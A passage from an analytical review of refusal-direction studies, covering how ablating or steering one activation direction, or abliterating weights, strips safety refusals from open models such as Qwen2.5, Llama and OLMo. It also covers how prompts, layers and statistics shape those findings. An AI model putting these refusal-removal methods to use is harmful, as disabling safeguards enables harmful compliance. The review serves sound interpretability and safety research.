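| OLMo-3-7B | 19 of 32 | 0.575 → 0 | 100% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 1.000 → 0 | 100% | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 | 0.900 → 0.475 | 47% | 0.75 → 0.604 |

OLMo lost all of its refusals while Llama kept more than half, even though their drops look fairly close in percentage points (57.5 for OLMo and 42.5 for Llama).

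Steering hardly worked on a fourth model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4 percent of its refusals, and one taken from the last token of its reasoning reversed none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the model write incoherent text.

Llama's resistance may be partly due to the intervention. Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer, which reduced refusal in Llama-3 8B, a close relative, from 0.95 to 0.01. One of the small reruns described earlier reached about 80 percent compliance on Llama-3.1-8B itself. The prompts and judges differ, so these numbers can't be compared directly with 0.475, but they make it likely that a single direction can suppress Llama's refusals.

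A second test on OLMo shows how much the result can depend on the way the refusal direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the activations at the output of layer 16, at every token, and left the weights unchanged. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 requests, with 33 new refusals and 17 new answers, while removing five random directions changed no decisions. The rise is odd because this method removes whatever the first 16 layers wrote along the direction, whereas the weight edit, as the paper describes it, only stops one layer from writing more. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Reblitz-Richardson treats the two methods as different instruments and bases the claim about removability on the weight edit. Someone who had run only the activation test would have concluded that OLMo's refusals do not depend on this direction in any simple way.

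Reblitz-Richardson's explanation for Llama is that its refusals depend on moral content in general, while OLMo's depend mostly on a narrower signal of harm. The evidence comes from patching, which means copying part of the activations from one request into a closely matched one and measuring how far the internal refusal signal moves. In OLMo, patching the part that represents moral content produced 24 percent of the full effect on refusal and 66 percent of the effect on moral judgement. In Llama, the figures were 85 and 79 percent. However, these figures come from different layers. When both models were compared at layer 12, OLMo's figures were 43 and 53 percent, so the contrast was smaller.

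This account fits Llama's loss of moral accuracy, which random directions of the same size did not cause, but it is still a guess about why the models differ. The models have different developers, tokenizers and training, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that lineage alone would explain the results just as well.

Size cannot be the main reason. In the small reruns, Qwen-1.8B-Chat reached a peak compliance of 91 percent and Llama-3.2-1B reached 21 percent, though the two are not far apart in size. The true gap is uncertain because baselines are missing. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) appears to contradict these results, since it reports that Qwen2.5 is harder to steer than Llama-3.1 at the same sizes. But that study altered the models' output scores instead of their activations and used other prompts and another judge, so the results can both be right.

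### Similar shifts, different answers

A model's internal state can shift far from refusal while the model still refuses. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found this in models that accept speech, each of which joins an audio front end to an ordinary text model. They converted 588 harmful and 588 benign prompts to audio with synthetic voices, computed a difference in means at various layers, and ablated it at one layer at a time.

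Their main measure is a refusal margin on the first token of the answer. Each possible token has a score z, and the margin compares typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", with typical openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure":

G = log Σ exp(z) over refusal openings − log Σ exp(z) over compliance openings

At G = 0 the two groups have equal weight, and each one-unit increase in G multiplies the odds of a refusal opening by about 2.7. In a separate run, Foo and Lee let the models write full answers and used a trained classifier to count how many of the original refusals had become harmful answers. The fourth column below contains sums that do not appear in their paper.

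| Model (text model inside) | G before | Change in G | Sum | Refusals turned harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (Qwen2.5) | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral (Ministral) | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox (Llama-3.1) | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA2.5 (Llama-3.1) | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0.00 |

The ablation changed the margin by the same order of magnitude in all four models, but its effect on answers ranged from removing three quarters of refusals to removing none. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with larger margins, so even after the ablation the odds still favoured a refusal opening, by roughly 230 to 1 and 9 to 1 respectively. This suggests that the ablation did much the same thing inside all four models, and that the answers differ because some models started with larger margins.

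Foo and Lee raise this possibility but warn that their data cannot establish it, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Ultravox also doesn't quite fit the pattern. It ended with a larger margin than DeSTA2.5, yet some of its refusals did turn harmful. A fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, has the same text model as Qwen2.5-Omni and a sum of −1.25, but only 24 percent of its refusals turned harmful. Its direction came from the same 41 prompts used to test it, so its change in margin is hard to compare with the other models' changes. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also refused fewer than 70 percent of harmful prompts at baseline, below the researchers' own threshold for a safe model.

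Both Llama-based models resisted the intervention, as Llama-3.1 partly did with the weight edit. Both studies changed a single layer, whereas the 2024 ablation covered every layer and worked on Llama-3 8B. Perhaps later layers in Llama restore a refusal signal that an earlier layer has lost. Ablating the direction in one, then several, then all layers of each model would test this with little compute.

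One result did carry over to every audio model. The largest effects came from the middle or late layers of the text model, and removing a direction where the audio enters had little effect. So part of a finding can hold on other models even if another part doesn't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* distinguishes five ways two models may share a mechanism: what it does, where it is, when it forms during training, how it connects to other parts, and what shape it has in the model's weights or activations.

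That paper's test case shows that models can agree in one respect but differ in another. It follows attention heads that look back at the previous token in four sizes of the small Pythia models, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, but their layers varied, even between runs with the same architecture and data. If changing the random seed can move a simple mechanism to another layer, a layer that works for refusal in one model family may well be wrong for the next.

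### Refusals that the model reasons its way into

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Steering can therefore affect the answer directly or change the reasoning that leads to it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to reason on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 JailbreakBench prompts, all of which the model refused without steering.

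The researchers first kept the model's original reasoning and steered the model away from refusal only while it wrote the answer. At the best layer, the model complied in 39 percent of its answers, or 43 percent with a direction taken from the end of the reasoning. Compliance was 70 percent when they left out the reasoning and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they gave this new reasoning to the unsteered model, it complied with 48 percent of the requests.

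The last figure is the most informative because that run involved no intervention on the activations. The text alone raised compliance from 0 to 48 percent, so the written reasoning must partly determine whether the model complies. The 70 percent is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original reasoning counteracted the steering, but their main results don't include a compliance rate for an unsteered model without reasoning. Removing the reasoning may by itself make this model more compliant.

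Whether the single-direction finding holds for this model depends on which of these numbers one compares with earlier work. A steered ordinary chat model writes every token under the intervention, so 94 percent is the fairest comparison, and by that measure the finding held up well. Researchers who stored the reasoning and regenerated only the answers would have reported a failure to replicate.

GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, yet the direction from the end of its prompt reversed only 4 percent of refusals. The gap between the two models is as wide as any between ordinary chat models, although one study added a vector and the other removed one. Reasoning does seem to matter in both models. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted into GPT-OSS's reasoning an argument that a benign request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. Opposite arguments turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance,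 and 5 of 10 on a repeat. These samples are tiny, but the results come from a different model family and method.

### A side effect that changed sign

Removing a refusal direction can also alter behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with "abliterated" copies, whose weights a third party had edited to delete the refusal direction. Each of the four versions made 5,400 predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, five for each of 60 shares in each of 18 weeks. All four received the same briefings, and none ever refused the task.

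The abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95 percent interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the data, and only the predicted rise in optimism was confirmed. The hypothesis about confidence concerned the share of predictions at 0.45 or below, which was practically zero in every version. The comparison of average confidence, where the sign reversed, was exploratory. A shift of 0.008 is also very small, though the share of Gemma's predictions at 0.60 or below grew from 16 to 30 percent. The reversal is worth testing in a new registered study, but it isn't yet an established difference between model families.

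Fafuła attributes the reversal to the base models because the same group, huihui-ai, produced both abliterated copies. But huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure, so it may have edited the two models at different layers or to different degrees. The study also did not test copies edited along a random direction, so it is unclear whether the optimism comes from removing the refusal direction in particular or from any edit of about that size.

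The study does show how easily differences in setup can look like differences between models. Gemma's abliterated copy came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the system prompt in the first run. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier pilot, which used model versions compressed with different tools, had suggested that abliteration removes doubt. In the corrected run, Gemma's stated confidence fell after abliteration.

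### Three other methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods, none of them related to refusal, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods each used only a few models.

One method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models and kept the best settings for each. On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain, from 0.26 to 0.32, was in Llama 1 7B, which is from the original family. The original scoring had also left out a normalisation step. With that step restored, the model's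 DoLa score on a second TruthfulQA measure fell from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples from a prompt into a vector and insert it into a prompt that has no examples. If the vector captures the task, the model should do about as well as it does with the examples in the prompt. The researchers used 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. In 35 percent of the model-task pairs, task vectors recovered at least 90 percent of the accuracy that five examples give. Function vectors did so in 20 percent of pairs with default settings and in 52 percent after a wider search. After that search, function vectors still recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs.

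Replacing the default settings with better ones raised the share of pairs in which function vectors worked from 20 to 52 percent, which eliminated two fifths of the failures. A large part of an apparent difference between models can therefore come from how well the settings suit each model, and this may be true of every failed replication in this section. Function vectors still fell short in 48 percent of pairs, even though the researchers counted each pair's best result over many settings, which favors the method.

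Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether features of the models, such as the number of layers, type of attention and vocabulary size, predicted where the three methods would fail, and found no clear pattern. The same may be true of refusal steering, although refusal may behave more uniformly than these tasks because developers train it into their models deliberately and in broadly similar ways.

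### Models as a sample

To generalise from tested models to untested ones, one can treat the tested models as a sample from a population. Suppose that a share q of all chat models lacks some effect. If researchers draw k models independently, the chance that every one of them shows the effect is (1 − q)^k. The largest q that still leaves this chance at 5 percent is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a study finds an effect in all three of its models, up to 63 percent of models could still lack it, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This upper bound falls to 45 percent with five models and 21 percent with thirteen, though the true share may be zero. Bringing the bound below 10 percent takes 29 models without a failure, and bringing it below 5 percent takes 59.

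The 13 models in the 2024 study come from only five families, so they count as fewer than 13 independent draws. A standard approximation divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of models per family (here 2.6) and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are. The study has 13 effective models if family members are unrelated (ρ = 0) and five if they are identical (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.5, it has about seven, and the bound is 34 percent. The real value of ρ is unknown, but the audio results suggest that it is well below 1, at least under single-layer ablation, since the two models built on Qwen2.5 differed by a factor of three.

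The same approach works for the size of an effect. Refusal fell by 57.5 points in OLMo, 100 in Qwen and 42.5 in Llama. As three observations, these have a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 30. The 95 percent interval for the average drop across models is

67 ± 4.30 × 30/√3, or about 67 ± 74

The factor of 4.30 is so large because three observations give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval runs from −7 to 141 points, but no drop can exceed 100, so the normal distribution that the formula assumes is a bad fit. The endpoints are therefore unreliable, but the width does show that three models give little information about the average over all models.

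Testing more models would narrow the interval considerably. If the standard deviation stayed at 30 points, ten models would narrow it to about ±21 and twenty to about ±14. With 10,000 prompts per model, Reblitz-Richardson would know each of the three drops almost exactly, but the interval would be just as wide. The interval also stays wide if we use the share of refusals removed, which allows for OLMo's low starting rate. That gives 82 ± 76 percent, or 63 ± 74 percent with GPT-OSS added at 4 percent.

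The formulas assume that models are drawn at random, but researchers do not choose them that way. Reblitz-Richardson made OLMo the main subject because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from throughout its training. Foo and Lee dropped a sixth audio model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing to begin with. That was sensible, but their results therefore describe only models that refuse fairly often. The formulas measure the uncertainty from having few models and leave out any bias in how researchers picked them.

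### Is one model enough?

An existence claim needs only one example, and Arditi and colleagues described their work as more of an existence proof. Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 1.0 to 0 is enough to support the claim that some chat models stop refusing when they lose a single direction, and Llama's result does not affect that claim. The remaining question is whether the prompts, the judge and the controls were good enough in that one model.

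A single model can also refute a universal claim, but here the evidence is less secure. GPT-OSS is a counterexample to "every chat model has such a direction" only if it has none, and Reblitz-Richardson tried only three directions, so another may exist. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find working directions that a difference in means would have missed.

People rarely treat a finding on one model only as evidence that an effect exists. Paper titles refer to "language models" without naming any, and a developer who reads the 2024 study wants to know whether its finding holds for a model built later. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* accepts that generality would not matter if each study aimed only to describe its own model, but argues that most interpretability research looks for mechanisms that many models share.

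A better defence, which the same paper considers, is that researchers could test each new model with automated tools instead of generalising. This is realistic for refusal directions, because the 2024 procedure needs only a few hundred prompts to find a vector. A developer would also learn more about a particular model this way than from any average over other models. But weak results are hard to interpret. When a new model keeps half its refusals, as Llama did, researchers need some knowledge of how other models behave to work out whether the model is resistant or the procedure was wrong for it.

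However, outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models. Ablation and steering require access to a model's activations or weights, so Da Silva and colleagues used only open models, as do nearly all studies of refusal directions. Yang and colleagues add that developers of closed reasoning models do not show the unaltered reasoning, so outsiders cannot repeat the Yang experiment on those models either. Developers do have this access to their own models, and Anthropic used it to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. Until developers publish comparable tests of refusal, the samples above can support conclusions only about open-weight models. Extending those conclusions to closed models requires assuming that their refusal training works in much the same way.

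## Do the prompts and settings decide the finding?

Even with a fixed model, researchers still choose the prompts, the layer and token from which they take a direction, and how strongly to apply it. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, but others can change it as much as switching models would.

### With and without a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues compared results with and without one on three Llama-2 and three Qwen chat models. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the refusal direction, which has the same effect as ablating the direction at every layer. They gave the models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the harmful-compliance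 rates in percent.

| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Leaving out the system prompt raised harmful compliance by 54 to 59 percentage points in the Llama-2 models. In Llama-2 7B, the number of harmful answers rose from 36 to 127 out of 159. Harmful compliance in the Qwen models changed by less than 10 points, and it fell in two of them.

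The system prompt also changes the apparent effect of model size. With it, compliance fell from 22.6 percent in the smallest Llama-2 model to 4.4 percent in the largest, which made the edit look less effective on larger models. Without it, the 70B model complied about as often as the 13B model.

Arditi and colleagues argue that the last column is the better estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because anyone who can edit a model's weights can also drop its system prompt. That seems right, but the column has no baseline, because they ran the unaltered models only with the system prompt in this comparison. Some of the 79.9 percent may therefore come from dropping the prompt rather than from removing the direction.

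They explain the gap between the two families by suggesting that the edit disables a model's own tendency to refuse but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact, though they acknowledge in the main text that this is speculation. Under its default prompt, Llama-2 is instructed to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen is instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Wang and colleagues later found that removing safety directions did little to a model instructed to refuse everything, which fits this account well.

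Another possible explanation is that a long safety prompt shifts the model's activations so that the extracted direction no longer matches the refusal signal. Swapping the two system prompts between the model families would be a simple first test, because the current comparison changes both the model and the wording.

Even before any intervention, OLMo's refusal rate in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments was 0.25, 0.575 or 0.62, depending on the request set and test setup.

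### How many extraction prompts, and which kind

Thirty-two prompts per class sounds like too few to locate a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes a check of this, at the layer and token used for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers first computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless prompts that it answered. They then drew 100 small samples, each with 32 prompts of both kinds, and computed the direction again. The small-sample directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90. (A table in the same appendix gives 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison, which would not change the conclusion.)

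A short calculation shows why so few prompts are enough. Let D be the length of the true difference between the class means, and let σ² be the variance of the activations within each class, summed over all dimensions. With n prompts per class, the sampling error in the difference has an expected squared length of 2σ²/n. In a space with so many dimensions, this error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so

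cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2σ²/(nD²))

A cosine of 0.96 at n = 32 means 2σ²/(nD²) is about 0.085. With 128 prompts per class, the term falls to 0.021 and the cosine rises to 0.99. With four per class, the number in Vauban's small test, the term rises to 0.68 and the cosine falls to 0.77. Going from four prompts to 32 therefore helps much more than going from 32 to 128.

The researchers also reran their steering experiment on Gemma with up to 128 prompts per category, and no rate changed by more than 4 points. This second check adds little because, at the steering strength they used, nearly every direction had already pushed refusal close to 100 percent.

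More prompts of the same kind reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct for a poor choice of prompts. The standard contrast subtracts answered harmless prompts from refused harmful ones, so it mixes harmfulness with refusal. The researchers also subtracted answered harmless prompts from wrongly refused harmless ones, which keeps harmfulness constant. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the standard one, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.10. Sampling error cannot explain this, since the similarity was still only 0.12 after averaging over many samples before comparing the two directions.

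A third contrast compares refused and answered harmful prompts, which also keeps harmfulness constant. Its direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the standard direction and 0.28 with the over-refusal direction. All three methods subtract answered prompts from refused prompts, and a researcher could reasonably call any of the resulting directions "the refusal direction".

The standard direction therefore seems to represent much besides refusal, most likely harmful subject matter. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' account that activations at the template tokens mostly represent refusal, although they studied other models. But the over-refusal direction is itself unreliable. When the researchers recomputed it from 23 wrongly refused prompts in XSTest, the new version had a cosine of only 0.15 with the original and 0.53 with the standard direction. Wrongly refused prompts may be too varied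 to share one direction.

Changing the prompt collection also mattered for the standard contrast. Directions from the large pool had a mean cosine of 0.70 with one computed from XSTest. By the formula given earlier, if all of the refusal signal lay along one of these directions, ablating the other would leave 1 − 0.70², or 51 percent, of the signal. A cosine of 0.96 would leave 8 percent, so the choice of collection can weaken ablation far more than using a sample of 32.

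### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early report of this problem. The study used 40 datasets, most covering different traits and opinions, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each test question had two answer options, one of which showed the trait. The researchers applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how much the model favoured that option, and fitted a line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. It is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when the vector pushes the model the other way.

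Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and in several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs. An average can hide this. If 60 of 100 questions have a slope of 1 and the other 40 have a slope of −0.5, the average is 0.4. Refusal studies can have the same problem, as in Reblitz-Richardson's activation test on OLMo, where new answers partly offset a larger number of new refusals.

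Part of the variation came from details that should not matter, such as whether the desired option was labelled A or B. This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the extraction data.

Tan and colleagues then compared two different models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The correlation was 0.586 when they tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model.

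This conclusion is tentative because most of the datasets also represent different behaviours. Some behaviours may be hard to steer whatever the prompts, which would produce the same correlation. Two models are also a small sample, and choosing between A and B is very different from writing a refusal. A test of how much the prompts themselves matter would keep the behaviour fixed and change only the dataset.

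### Seven datasets for one behaviour

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) expected that a model's own fine-tuning data would give the best steering vectors for refusal, since the model learned when to refuse from that data. Their main test model was Tülu-3-8B, whose training data is public and includes three of the seven datasets they used. The training data of the comparison model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is undisclosed, and none of the seven datasets is known to be in it.

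Each dataset supplied 128 examples of refusal and 128 of compliance, and all vectors came from the same layer and token. The researchers subtracted each vector on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones. They counted a prompt as flipped if any steering strength they tried produced the intended change in a readable answer. The score below is the share of flipped prompts, averaged over the two steering directions.

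| Source of the vector | In Tülu's training data? | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

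The choice of dataset changed the score by 0.26 on Tülu and 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets ranked in nearly the same order on both models, which supports Tan and colleagues' view with the behaviour held constant. This is weaker evidence about models, however, because both started from the same base model.

The results do not support a special advantage for a model's own training data. Averaged over the rows above, Tülu's training datasets beat the others by 0.07 on Tülu but by 0.09 on Llama, where they should have no advantage. CoCoNot rows that Tülu had trained on did no better than those left out of its training. Much of the gap also comes from one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the gap shrinks to 0.01 on Tülu and 0.04 on Llama. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets' effectiveness extends beyond the model trained on them.

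Another experiment held the number of prompts fixed and changed which prompts were used. Bodin and colleagues pooled the seven datasets and drew ten random subsets, each with 128 examples per class. On Llama, the resulting vectors scored between 0.929 and 0.965. The researchers also selected subsets of the same size using membership-inference scores, which estimate how likely it is that a model saw an example in training. With the same pool, layer and model, the examples ranked highest on one of these scores, Min-K%++, produced a vector that scored only 0.489, and the lowest-ranked produced one that scored 0.915. The researchers suggest that the selection left the refusal and compliance examples less clearly separated.

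### What predicts a good prompt set

Separation is one of two predictors that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found on 36 two-option datasets of the kind Tan and colleagues used. Braun tested only Llama-2 7B. The measure takes each activation's component along the steering vector and asks how far apart the two classes are relative to the spread within them:

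d′ = (mean of positive examples − mean of negative examples) / typical standard deviation within a class

The other predictor is how well the individual examples agree with the average. Each positive example is paired with a negative one, and the steering vector is the mean of the pairs' activation differences. If two pairs differ by (3, 3) and (3, 5), their mean is (3, 4), and both have a cosine of about 0.99 with it. Two pairs that differ by (6, 0) and (0, 8) give the same steering vector, but their cosines with it are only 0.6 and 0.8, so it represents neither pair well.

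Steering was more reliable on datasets with better separation and closer agreement. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across behaviours, which other differences between them could partly explain.

The predictors are also harder to use for refusal. Agreement requires matched pairs, and the usual harmful and harmless prompts are not paired. Separation does not require pairs, but it may be high for the wrong reason, such as differences in topic and style between AdvBench and Alpaca.

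Braun also compared seven types of extraction prompt for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

### Before or after the model answers

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences when they changed which text and tokens the activations came from. They took activations from a prompt that asks for a behaviour, an answer that shows it, or both together. For each, they used either the last token or the average over all tokens, making six sources. They tested vectors from these sources on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 targets ranging from mentioning cats to refusing.

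The average success rate was 0.476 using only the last token of the prompt and 0.198 using the mean over the answer alone. The answer-only source was the weakest on average, even though the behaviour is plainly visible in the answer text. The ranking varied between models. In Qwen, the mean over prompt and answer together did slightly better than the last token of the prompt, at 0.527 against 0.506.

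Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that activations at the end of the prompt prepare the model's answer, while later activations partly record what it has already written. To test this, they built prompts that stop just before the target behaviour would appear, such as a half-finished sentence whose next word should be "dog". These prompts gave the best vectors in all three models when they also included an instruction and three worked examples.

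Refusal is only one of the 20 targets and makes up a quarter of the average, so these figures may not hold for refusal alone. If they do, most refusal studies already use a good source, because they read activations at the end of the prompt. The main exception is Wang and colleagues' failed attempt to control general refusal, which used vectors from the end of finished answers. The corresponding source here, the last token of prompt and answer together, averaged only 0.248. This is further reason to suspect that their method caused part of the failure.

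### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer, token position and steering strength separately for each model, and the choices can differ widely. Arditi and colleagues list three models with 80 layers each, and their procedure took the direction from layer 21 in Llama-2 70B, layer 25 in Llama-3 70B and layer 62 in Qwen 72B.

Some of the selected vectors barely qualified. Each had to induce refusal when added to harmless prompts, with an average score above zero. Llama-3 70B's vector scored 0.126, while those of the other 12 models scored above 1. A slightly stricter cutoff would have given Llama-3 70B a different refusal direction.

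The score itself is a shortcut. To avoid generating full answers for every candidate, the researchers looked only at the first token. If P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a model's refusals, the score is

log(P / (1 − P))

For Llama-3, the list has one token, the "I" of "I cannot". An answer that begins "I'm happy to help" starts with the same token, so a vector that produced such answers would look worse than it was. The shortcut affects vector selection but not the final refusal scores, which come from full answers.

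Settings can also differ for a single model within one paper. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses Llama vectors from layer 16 and the second-to-last prompt token for steering, but from layer 12 and the fifth-to-last token for ablation. The comparison between adding and removing a direction in Llama is therefore partly a comparison between different vectors.

The same paper used steering strengths of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Its stated rule was to use the smallest strength that made the model refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a threshold. In its sweep on Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions already met the 90 percent target at a strength of 10, a tenth of the strength used in the main comparison. The saturation described earlier therefore resulted partly from using the higher strength.

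Different test prompts can need different strengths too. Bodin and colleagues steered Tülu with a vector from the pooled data. The median HarmBench prompt first flipped to compliance at a strength of 5, while the median prompt in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, flipped to refusal at a strength of 1. A study that tried only a strength of 3 would have found the vector good at causing refusal and poor at removing it.

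Some evidence suggests that settings don't always decide the finding. In the study of the 11 refusal directions, researchers varied the layer of their sparse-autoencoder vectors, and whether they added them while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or both. Vectors needed less strength when they were added at later layers or more often, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal kept the same shape. So settings can change the strength a vector needs without changing what it does, though researchers have to compare whole trade-off curves rather than single points to see this.

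The chat template and the filtering of test prompts are easier to overlook. Fafuła had to discard a run because of the chat template. Keeping only the prompts that the unaltered model refuses means that each model is tested on a different set. The ablation results for the 11 directions come from 227 prompts for Gemma, 232 for Qwen and 203 for Llama, so a difference between those models may partly reflect which prompts were kept.

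### Picking the best of many

Trying many settings and reporting the best one makes a result look better than it is, because every measured score depends partly on chance and the best score is probably high partly by chance.

Suppose 160 candidate vectors all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and a researcher tests each on 32 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/32), or about 9 percentage points. The highest of 160 independent results is on average about 2.7 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring vector will appear to succeed about 73 percent of the time. On new prompts, it will succeed 50 percent of the time.

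This example exaggerates the problem for refusal directions. Vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, so their errors are similar too, and 160 candidates may be equivalent to only about ten independent ones. The best of ten would appear to succeed about 64 percent of the time. Chance also can't raise a success rate much when it is already near 100 percent. The inflation should therefore be greatest for middling results, which are the ones studies disagree about.

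Testing the chosen vector on fresh prompts removes this inflation. Arditi and colleagues did this, so luck in the selection cannot explain the drop in refusal on JailbreakBench. Their test does not show how many of the other candidates would also have reduced refusal.

Ye and colleagues report the best score for each source over a grid of layers and steering strengths. Choosing the best score favors lucky results, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Comparisons between sources with equally large grids may still be fair, because luck raises all of the scores.

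Bodin and colleagues' measure goes further and chooses the best strength separately for each prompt. This is a reasonable way to test whether a vector can flip a prompt at all, but a developer has to pick one strength before seeing the prompt. Each extra strength also gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly counted 2 percent of answers as flipped, and its errors were independent, 11 attempts would produce at least one false flip for about 20 percent of prompts. Scores of 0.99 and 0.96 under this measure are therefore hard to compare with a refusal rate measured at a single strength.

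## How much can a test of a hundred prompts show?

Many refusal studies test each condition on about 100 prompts, and some use 20 or fewer. A second set of 100 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different refusal rate, even with the same model, settings and judge. This variation hardly matters for large effects, but it can make two sound studies of a moderate effect disagree.

### The margin of error on one refusal rate

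Suppose a model refuses prompts of a certain kind with probability p. If a refusal scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the scores have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95 percent of the time, which gives an interval of 90 ± 5.9 percent, or 84 to 96 percent. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many prompts.

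Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this standard error with every score, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated small benchmarks with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

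That shortfall is small, but the formula becomes unreliable near 0 and 100 percent, where refusal rates often lie. If a model refuses 0 of 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Yet a model with a true refusal rate of 3 percent would refuse none of the prompts in about 5 percent of such samples (0.97^100). So when ablation leaves no refusals in 100 prompts, the true rate is probably below 3 or 4 percent, but it may not be zero.

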